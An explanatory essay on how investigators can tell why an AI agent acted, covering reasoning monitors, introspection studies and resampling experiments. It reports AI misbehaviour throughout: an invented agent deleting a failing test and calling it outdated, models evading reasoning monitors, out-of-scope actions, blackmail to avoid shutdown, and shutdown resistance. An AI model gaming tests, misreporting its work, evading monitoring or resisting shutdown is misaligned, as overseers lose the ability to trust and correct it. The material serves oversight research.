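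Models can also do more than before without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier models could manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. The tests come from AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

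Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In a study from March 2026, OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Six months later, the rate for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens was 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These rates may not be directly comparable with the March ones because they cover only one range of lengths, but the large increase from Sol to Astra is on the same measure.

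OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. Those tests don't show whether Astra would evade monitoring unprompted. The company has also seen no sign of Astra hiding one line of reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring about long, complicated plans, but less so about choices like the deleted test, which need little reasoning.

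A model that developers designed to reason without text would be a bigger change. Today the sequence of tokens determines what the model computes next, apart from the random draw. Suppose a future model also passed a set of numbers $h$ from each step to the next:

$$(S_{k+1}, h_{k+1}) = \mathcal{M}(S_k, h_k)$$

Two runs could then have the same transcript up to some point but different values of $h$, and they might go on to do different things for reasons that no reader could find in the text. Investigators could no longer recompute the activations from the saved tokens alone. They would also need $h$, which developers would have to record while the model was running unless someone could rebuild it by repeating every step from the start.

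### A monitor that missed more when it read more

Companies read written reasoning after an incident, and they also use monitors, which are models that review another model's transcript and flag violations. A monitor would presumably do better with more of the transcript to read.

AISI, however, found that a monitor missed more violations when it could read the monitored model's reasoning. The test appears in OpenAI's safety report on its new models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the older GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that involved no real systems. The monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it had only the log of actions, and 51% when it also had the full written reasoning.

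Exame, the source of this account, notes that the card doesn't say how many transcripts were compared or explain why the monitor got worse. If the monitor reviewed the same violations both times, and the percentages are rounded shares of that set, there were at least 37 violations, because no smaller set can produce both 19% and 51%. With 37 violations, and the two conditions treated as separate samples, a rough 95% range for the increase would be 12 to 53 percentage points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

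The lack of an explanation is the more serious gap. The monitor may have accepted innocent-sounding justifications in the reasoning, or the extra text may have been so long that the monitor lost track of the actions. AISI raises the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots, in which case an argument that convinced GPT-6 Astra might also convince its successor. Testing a monitor from another company would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

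The false alarm rate matters too, because the two miss rates alone can't show whether the reasoning made the monitor worse at recognizing violations or just less likely to flag any transcript. A monitor that flagged every transcript would miss no violations, and one that became less likely to flag anything would miss more violations but also raise fewer false alarms.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. Exame mentions tests at the machine-learning conference ICML in which monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also thinks that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, though he expects this to stop working where it matters most. The card's overview, which he quotes, says that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better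 than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. However, Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something went wrong.

More information shouldn't make a sensible reader's judgments worse on average, because the reader could always ignore it. If it does, the reader is giving it too much weight. To guard against this, the programmer can judge the actions first, write down the verdict, and only then read the reasoning, flagging the run if either raises a concern. As long as the reasoning can't change the first verdict, this method can't miss more violations than judging the actions alone, which missed 19% in AISI's test. It will produce more false alarms, so someone needs time to check them.

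### Rules for reading

When a model states a reason, the reader can conclude that the model offered that justification and that the words were part of its input from then on. Concluding that the model acted on the reason requires more evidence, ideally from changing the consideration and running the decision again.

Some stated reasons deserve more belief than others. If an agent deletes a test and writes "the test is outdated", it has given an excuse that almost any agent might give. Suppose it had instead written "if I delete this, the suite will pass". To use invented figures, an agent that only wanted the suite to pass might write this 30% of the time, while an agent that sincerely thought the test outdated might write it 3% of the time. The sentence is then 10 times as likely under the less flattering explanation. An unflattering reason is better evidence than a respectable one because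 the model would have fewer other motives for writing it.

The same limits apply when a model writes that it suspects a test. According to Exame, a November 2026 study by OpenAI found that six models wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled sessions in which people used Codex for real work. Such a remark is good evidence that the possibility came up in the model's reasoning. It doesn't establish that this changed the model's behavior, but an investigator should be slower to assume that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

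A factor that the written reasoning doesn't mention may still have influenced the output, as the hint experiments show. The omission alone isn't evidence of concealment, since models leave out harmless influences as well as embarrassing ones. Before interpreting an omission, an investigator has to make sure that the text is the full reasoning and not a summary that left out the relevant line.

Missing reasoning is more informative when the task should have required the model to write some. If a model gives the right answer to a problem that normally takes it pages of working, but writes none, it may have found the answer somewhere, such as in a file it opened earlier. The investigator has to know what that particular model can solve without written working. A solution to a 20-minute problem with no working would have been suspicious from the models AISI tested before GPT-6 Astra, but not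 from Astra.

When a system's written reasoning contradicts its actions, the contradiction can rule out some explanations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An investigator can't explain those attacks by supposing that the model overlooked the limit. The grounds it gave need the same checks as any other stated reasons. AISI also cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

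If two statements in the text contradict each other, one may be wrong, or they may answer different questions. Suppose the voucher agent wrote "this test covers the current rules" while editing the code, and "the test is outdated" ten minutes later. The programmer should look at what happened in between. If the agent found a note saying the shop had dropped expiry dates, it had grounds for changing its assessment. If nothing happened except two failed edits, the later sentence looks like a rationalization.

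## Asking the system why it acted

The programmer could ask the agent why it deleted the voucher test. The agent will almost certainly reply, and the reply will probably sound sensible. But the reply will be a new output, written after the deletion in answer to a question the agent didn't face when it acted.

### How to put the question

An investigator copies the transcript up to a chosen point, $S_k$, adds a question, $q$, and runs the model on the result, $S_k \oplus q$. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the transcript, so, unlike with a human witness, the investigator can ask a hundred questions without one answer affecting the next.

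The answers will vary between runs because the model's output is partly random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating the output of a single run as definitive. Suppose the agent answers "it was outdated" in 30 of 50 runs and "the suite had to pass" in the other 20. The 60% is how often the model gives the first answer to that wording of the question, not the probability that the first reason is the real one.

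The point at which the programmer stops the transcript to ask also affects the answer. After the closing message, the transcript says twice that the test is outdated, and the model can copy that claim. If the programmer stops just after the second failed edit, the model hasn't yet written anything about the test's age, so it has no such claim to copy. But a question about the test may prompt a judgement that the agent wouldn't otherwise have made.

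Boppana and colleagues used a simple version of this. They cut a model's reasoning short, forced it to answer, and read the probabilities of the four options directly instead of sampling many answers. This works for multiple-choice questions, but it only shows which option the model favours, not why.

The investigator also has to know what information the model has access to when it replies. If the software has dropped the earlier reasoning or replaced it with a summary, the model has to guess at its reasons from what remains.

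### What the answer can draw on

When a model is asked why it acted, it can use the transcript, which other people and models can also read. It also has the activations it computes from the transcript. These depend on its weights, so another model would compute different activations from the same text. A model could therefore report something about its earlier computation that nobody could learn from the text.

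A reply that fits the transcript doesn't show that the system drew on its internal states to explain its action. Anyone who reads about two failed edits, followed by "the test is outdated", could offer the same explanation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use the term "privileged access" for cases where the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for.

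A model can appear to have privileged access to its internal states without having it. In some earlier studies, experimenters sorted texts into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model examples, and asked it to sort new texts. The models did well, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well or better. When they used groups unrelated to the texts' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group.

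Sometimes there is no reason why a model took one action rather than another. If it gave "delete the test" a 60% chance and "report the failure" a 40% chance, a random draw determined which one it did. If asked why it deleted the test instead of reporting the failure, the model will probably still give a reason.

### The stocking experiment

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

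In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named a detergent, among other things. Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

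People also named causes that had made no difference. Of the students who read a story containing a description of a baby's messy crib, 86% said the passage had increased the story's emotional impact. Students who read the story without the passage reported practically the same impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked why they acted, they answer by judging what would be a plausible cause. Their best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment made predictions very similar to the participants' reports. If participants had been drawing on an inner record, their accounts should have differed from those of outsiders. Under their theory, people's answers are still accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

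The stocking experiment has weaknesses, some of which the paper admits. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and position may have been only one of several things that influenced their choice. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related study found evidence that people did have access to these processes.

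A more recent article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the usual reading of the experiment confuses a decision with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she chose the last pair because it seemed the best, without knowing that its position made it seem so. This is a good objection to the claim that people know nothing about their decisions, but it is less reassuring for an investigator. The agent might likewise report correctly that it judged the test outdated, without being able to report that two failed edits had led it to that judgement.

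### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum while the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

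The model's explanation, which describes carrying, is wrong about how the model added 36 and 59. Its training text presumably contained many explanations of carrying and none of the two paths it used, so it gave the explanation a person would give. That explanation would still be a good answer to a pupil who asked how to add the two numbers, and it justifies the result, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right.

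### Planting a concept

To test whether a model can ever report on its internal states, experimenters need to know what those states are. As with hints, they can plant something and see whether the model mentions it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference, which roughly represents bread, to the model's activations in another conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, and what it was about.

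To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then name the concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 managed this in about 20% of trials. None of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often.

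A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence that there had been none. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The model also generally needed to be told about the set-up to report injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

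Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it acted. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on the earlier activations. An investigator would want a model's answers to depend on them, but here that led the model to claim an intention that Lindsey had planted.

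In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights. The models detected that something had happened far more often than they correctly identified what it was. When Alibaba's Qwen model guessed wrong, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because in both cases a real signal that something is unusual comes with a made-up story about its content.

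Their controls also show that a "yes" has to be read carefully. At one of the settings that gave the best results, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so it still seems to detect some of them. Small open models may not detect any. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept made them more likely to agree that the Moon is made of green cheese, by as much as it made them more likely to report the injection.

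### Wording and training

Changes unrelated to self-knowledge can greatly affect these reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept while a smaller Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. An investigator is in a similar position, asking about a state after it has passed. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. The probability rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such a change.

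But the same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. With a vaguer question, the smaller Qwen model did best, at 84%, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the document with meaningless filler text. Nobody questioning a model after an incident would know in advance which wording to use.

Training also affects these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another family of models, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training can also suppress reports. Removing the part of a Gemma model's activations associated with refusing requests made it detect far more injections.

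| Model and condition | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | Said yes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting (Lindsey) | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each figure (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
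| The same, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

With only 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate for Qwen could still be nearly 10%.

Singh and colleagues doubt that even the successes show models detecting a change to their activations. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one here too. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they failed to tell the two apart, so they may be detecting only that something is odd.

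Singh and colleagues also argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own states as states, which accurate reports alone can't establish. An investigator doesn't need real introspection, since even a crude internal alarm would be useful if it went off at the right times. But an alarm that signals only "something is odd" wouldn't show the programmer whether the agent deleted the test because it was old or because it was failing.

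### Explanations as predictions

If a model's explanation correctly describes how it decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

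$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Going from 70% to 79%, for instance, would score 0.3.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They helped least with moral dilemmas (6%) and most with diabetes (43%). Depending on the model, about 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

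An explanation might help simply because it's sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to models from other families.

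These were also simple yes-or-no questions that gave the models no obvious reason to mislead anyone. The scores are averages, so an explanation that describes a model's usual habits can score well by predicting most of its answers and still be wrong about the run under investigation.

### Telling a report from a guess

The programmer can run a similar check by giving the same transcript, including the written reasoning, to another developer's model and asking why the agent deleted the test. Suppose 45 of the agent's 50 answers are "outdated" and the other model gives the same answer 44 times. The answer may be true, but it adds nothing that a reader couldn't have inferred from the transcript.

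The result would be more interesting if the programmer stopped both transcripts before the word "outdated" appeared and asked each model what the agent would do next, and why. If the agent predicts 30 times out of 50 that it will delete the test as outdated, and the other model predicts this only 6 times, the agent's answers contain information about itself that the other model lacked. The agent could have got this information without inspecting its own states. Singh and colleagues note of similar results that a model may predict its own behaviour by, in effect, making the decision again. Such predictions would still help the programmer decide whether to trust the agent with the next job.

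The programmer can check whether a question is leading by rewording it. Suppose the programmer asks "Did you delete it so that the suite would pass?" 50 times and the agent says yes 40 times. The programmer should then ask whether the agent deleted the test because it ran too slowly, when nothing in the run suggests that speed was a problem. If the agent says yes to that 38 times out of 50, the 40 yeses are very weak evidence of its motive. The second question measures a false-alarm rate for motives, as the questions about cheese and cows did for injected thoughts. The programmer can also insert a command that the agent never ran and ask why it ran it. An agent that explains this command as readily as the real deletion would probably explain any command it was shown.

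But stable answers aren't necessarily true. Claude 3.5 Haiku might say it carried the 1 however the question is worded, and still be wrong about how it added 36 and 59. An answer is more useful if it predicts something the programmer hasn't yet seen. "I deleted it because it was outdated" implies that the agent would have kept a current test. The programmer can also ask the agent directly what would have had to be different for it to leave the test alone. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates such answers by making the change the model proposes and checking whether its decision flips. If the agent replies that it would have kept a test written last week, the programmer can change the date and see whether the agent keeps the test.

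## Running the decision again with one thing changed

The programmer copies the transcript up to a chosen point, changes only the date on the voucher test, and has the model continue from there many times. Researchers call this resampling. The programmer can then use how often the agent deletes the test as evidence, instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

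Let $S_k$ be the transcript up to the restart point, $S_k'$ the same transcript after one edit, and $a$ the action under investigation. The effect is the rate of the action from the original transcript minus its rate after the edit:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid S_k) - P(a \mid S_k')$$

An agent can arrive at the same action through countless different texts, so nobody can calculate these probabilities directly. The investigator instead runs the model $n$ times from each version and counts. If the action occurs at rates $\hat p$ and $\hat p'$, a 95% interval for the effect is roughly

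$$(\hat p - \hat p') \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{\hat p'(1-\hat p')}{n}}$$

The unedited version needs to be rerun too. The agent deleted the test in the original run, but one run can't show whether it does so nearly always or one time in fifty.

### Where to restart, what to edit and what to count

The restart point determines which of the agent's earlier steps stay fixed in the reruns. If the programmer restarts after the agent has written "the test is outdated, so I'll remove it", the agent will delete the test in almost every rerun, whatever led it to write that. Restarting from the beginning avoids this, but in some reruns the agent may then fix the voucher code at the first attempt and never have to decide whether to delete the test.

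Changing the instructions tests whether the agent was responding to what the user asked for. Changing the evidence, such as a date in a file, tests whether it was responding to a fact about the world. Changing the written reasoning tests whether a particular sentence affected what came next. Investigators edited the transcript of a run in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and anyone with the model's weights can edit its activations too. If investigators edit the evidence, they also have to make the files on the machine match the edited transcript, or the agent may reopen the file and find the old date.

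The investigator also has to decide how long each rerun lasts. Stopping after the agent's next command takes little compute and doesn't require working tools. But if the agent first opens the file's history and deletes the test three commands later, the investigator would wrongly record that it kept the test.

Grading is easy when a script can check whether the file still exists. But an agent can also disable a test by marking it as skipped or rewriting it to always pass, so the programmer should decide beforehand whether those count as deletions. For behaviour such as making a threat, investigators usually have another model read the output. A grader that misses a tenth of the deletions in every version shrinks each difference between versions by a tenth, while one that misses more in one version than in another can produce a difference where there is none.

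### The deleted test, 600 times

In this invented example, the programmer restarts the run just after the second failed edit, before the agent has written anything about the test's age. The programmer runs each version 200 times, for up to 30 commands each time, and counts a deletion if the test file is gone at the end.

| Version | Deletions | Rate | Unedited rate minus this rate | 95% interval |
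|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 124 | 62% | | |
| The file plainly shows that the test is current | 120 | 60% | 2 points | about −8 to 12 |
| The instruction says that the suite need not pass | 18 | 9% | 53 points | about 45 to 61 |

If the agent usually deleted the test because the test was outdated, showing that it was current should have prevented most of the deletions. According to the interval, the edit lowered the 62% deletion rate by at most 12 percentage points. The edit may still have had a small effect. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 2,000 runs of each version.

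The programmer should check that the agent took in the new evidence, for example by asking it in a fresh copy of the edited transcript whether the test is current. The programmer should also read the 120 runs in which the agent deleted a plainly current test. If the agent still called the test outdated in most of them, that claim was a rationalization in those runs, and probably in the original run too.

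The instruction clearly mattered, but it's less clear how. The agent may have treated the need for a passing suite as a reason, or the word "pass" may have made a delete command more likely without the agent weighing anything. Rewording the instruction as "get the build green" would help tell these apart, since a real reason should have the same effect in different words. The edit may also have changed two things at once, because telling an agent that the suite need not pass could suggest that someone else is handling the failing test. The programmer could check this with a version that keeps the original instruction but adds that a colleague is fixing the voucher code.

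### Which written steps matter

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to find which sentences in a model's reasoning affect what it does. In its fictional scenario, a model called Alex handles a company's email and learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models in this role threaten to expose him. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

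Removing a sentence often doesn't remove the idea, because the model writes it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, and defined the sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this took. They waited until then to measure how much the outcomes had changed.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took one to four attempts to remove. Removing them changed the outcomes by 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 62%, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Kyle to say that the affair would come out, were harder to remove and had a larger effect on the outcomes.

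The threat of being wiped may still have contributed to the blackmail. The researchers removed sentences from the reasoning but left the emails alone, so the threat was still there in every rerun, and a model could respond to it without writing about its survival. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. Testing the threat itself would mean editing the emails.

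Researchers also studied how a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified pushed it towards rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. An investigator who looked only for sentences that tend to precede a rejection would have mistaken this one for a cause.

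Only the name on each résumé changed, suggesting either a Black woman or a white man. On average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. "Overqualified" could therefore be a real influence on a rejection even though the name influenced whether the model thought of it, so neither "reason" nor "rationalization" fully describes it.

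Resampling covers many possible continuations, whereas an investigator often cares about one. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the text that the model actually wrote. They remove one earlier step, $y_\tau$, and calculate how much less probable a later step, $y_t$, becomes:

$$\log P(y_t \mid \text{everything before it}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{the same without } y_\tau)$$

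They average this over the tokens in the later step, then fit a model that adds up the influences of all the earlier steps. The method takes much less compute than resampling because the model doesn't have to generate anything new. For the voucher run, the programmer could remove "the test is outdated" and see how much less likely the exact delete command becomes. But if the agent would have found another way to remove the test, the command could become much less likely while the deletion rate stays the same.

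### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In 2025, several researchers reported that language models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. One explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined one of these experiments that year and considered a more mundane explanation, that the models had a task to finish and the instructions didn't make clear whether the task or the shutdown came first. When they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

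This is good evidence that ambiguity was important in that experiment. A model determined to survive should have kept resisting. But a model whose preference for survival was too weak to override a clear order would also have stopped. The edit gave the model a stronger reason to comply and left the threat to it unchanged.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) recommend the complementary experiment, which varies the threat to the model. They point out that researchers who find shutdown resistance have often designed the situation to produce it, and might have been able to manipulate the model into many other behaviors. If self-preservation is the cause, the same kind of interference should become more common when the model is under threat. They also suggest comparing cases where interference would change the outcome with cases where it wouldn't, since a model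 acting to preserve itself has little reason to interfere in the second kind.

### Twelve features of the situation

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at AISI, varied 12 features of the situation at once. They called six of these strategic, because they affect whether misbehaving would serve a system with goals of its own:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether its goals conflict with those of the humans
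- whether it faces replacement or restriction
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether misbehaving would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six included instructions to act independently, instructions not to misbehave, irrelevant filler text and the date. The researchers admit that the division is a judgement call.

They built 11 situations in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending its own discontinuation. For each run, they set the features at random and independently of one another. With over 600,000 runs of 23 models, they could estimate each feature's effect separately by fitting

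$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $p$ is the probability of misbehaviour, $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the features and $b$ is a baseline for the model and situation.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. The first multiplies the odds by about 5 and the second by about 1.2. In the deleted-test example, saying that the suite doesn't have to pass divides the odds of deletion by about 16.

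Strategic and non-strategic features explained misbehaviour about equally well. The features with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict of goals, instructions against misbehaving, and instructions about acting independently. The threat to the model wasn't among them. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflicts of goals, although individual models varied a lot. Because these results are averages over many situations, they can suggest which edits to try first on a particular transcript, but an investigator still has to try them.

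Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they altered the scenarios until some appeared. This can create false effects. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, the rate they end up with will be partly due to luck. When they then remove the threat, the rate is likely to fall even if the threat had no effect, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. The researchers reduced this risk by trying out their changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

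The programmer can make the same mistake by trying edit after edit. If 20 edits make no difference and the comparisons are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero. Any edit that seems to make a difference needs a second set of runs before anybody relies on it.

### Edits that don't fit, and effects that remain

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it is unlike what the model would have written. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other runs or models barely changed the outcome. They then generated many continuations from the same point and picked ones that happened to express the intended thought. Some of these eliminated blackmail.

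If the programmer types "this test is current" into the agent's reasoning and nothing changes, the sentence may have been out of place. Using one of the model's own sentences helps, but it can add more than the intended fact. For example, "Wait, this test is current, so I should report the failure" also contains a decision. In the 600-run example, the programmer avoided this problem by changing the file and leaving the reasoning alone.

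Removing a cause also leaves its earlier effects in place. Macar and colleagues showed this with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer, and for each question they found reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model longer and longer portions of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The more of the earlier reasoning the model had, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model was also less inclined to stop and reconsider when it had the hint, writing "Wait" 30% less often.

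The programmer's 53 points have a similar limitation. Every rerun began after two failed edits, which the agent made while it believed the suite had to pass, so the figure measures only the instruction's effect from that point on. The effect on the whole job could be larger or smaller, and measuring it would require rerunning the job from the beginning.

### Causes that hide one another

Changing one thing at a time fails when two causes are each enough to produce the act, which philosophers call overdetermination. Imagine a second agent whose user wants a passing suite and has also asked it to clear out old tests. Its deletion rates, again invented, might be:

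| | Suite must pass | Suite need not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test looks old | 62% | 60% |
| Test is plainly current | 61% | 8% |

Saying that the suite need not pass lowers the rate by 2 points, and making the test current lowers it by 1, but making both edits together lowers it by 54. An investigator who tried each edit only by itself would think that neither mattered.

In the 600-run example, the test's age can't have caused most of the deletions by itself, because the rate fell to 9% when the suite no longer had to pass, even though the test was the same. The programmer hasn't tried both edits together, which would show whether age contributed to the remaining 9%.

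The number of runs grows quickly when testing combinations. Ten possible causes make 45 pairs, which require 9,000 runs at 200 runs per pair. One version of Wei and colleagues' method also removes steps in pairs, but it still adds up separate influences, so it can't represent two steps that are each sufficient. They mention that a different formula could.

One cause may also take over only when another is missing. Macar and colleagues' resilient sentences are a bit like this, since the model writes the idea again when somebody removes it. Longer reruns give the agent more chances to reach the same result by another route, so an edit can have a large effect on the next command and almost none on whether the test survives. It's worth recording both effects.

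### From a rate to a single event

The programmer wanted to know why the agent deleted the test on one occasion, but so far has only rates. Of 100 runs with the original instruction, 62 end in deletion. We assume there is a definite answer to what would have happened in each run without the requirement that the suite pass. Only 9 of the 100 would then have ended in deletion, so at least 53 of the 62 deletions depended on that requirement. If the original run was typical of those 62, the chance that its deletion depended on the requirement is at least 85%.

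The same arithmetic is much less informative about the test's age. The edit lowered the rate from 62% to 60%. It may have prevented 2 deletions in every 100 runs and caused none, or it may have prevented 40 and caused 38 others, perhaps because a brand-new test that fails looks like somebody's mistake. The share of deletions that depended on age could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 65%, even ignoring sampling error. The higher figures seem unlikely, but to rule them out, the programmer would have to check whether the edit has opposite effects in different groups of runs.

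The assumption behind this arithmetic is also doubtful, because when a model picks its tokens partly at random, there may be no fact about which ones it would have picked after a different instruction. An investigator can reuse the same random numbers for both versions, but once the two texts differ, the same number can select an unrelated token.

Restarting later makes the reruns more like the original run, because they share more of its history. But everything before the restart point is then fixed, so its influence is harder to test. A reasonable compromise is to restart from several points and see where the deletion rate jumps. If the rate rises from 62% to 98% once the agent has written a particular sentence, that sentence deserves a closer look, though it may only record a decision the model had already made.

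### When the agent suspects a test

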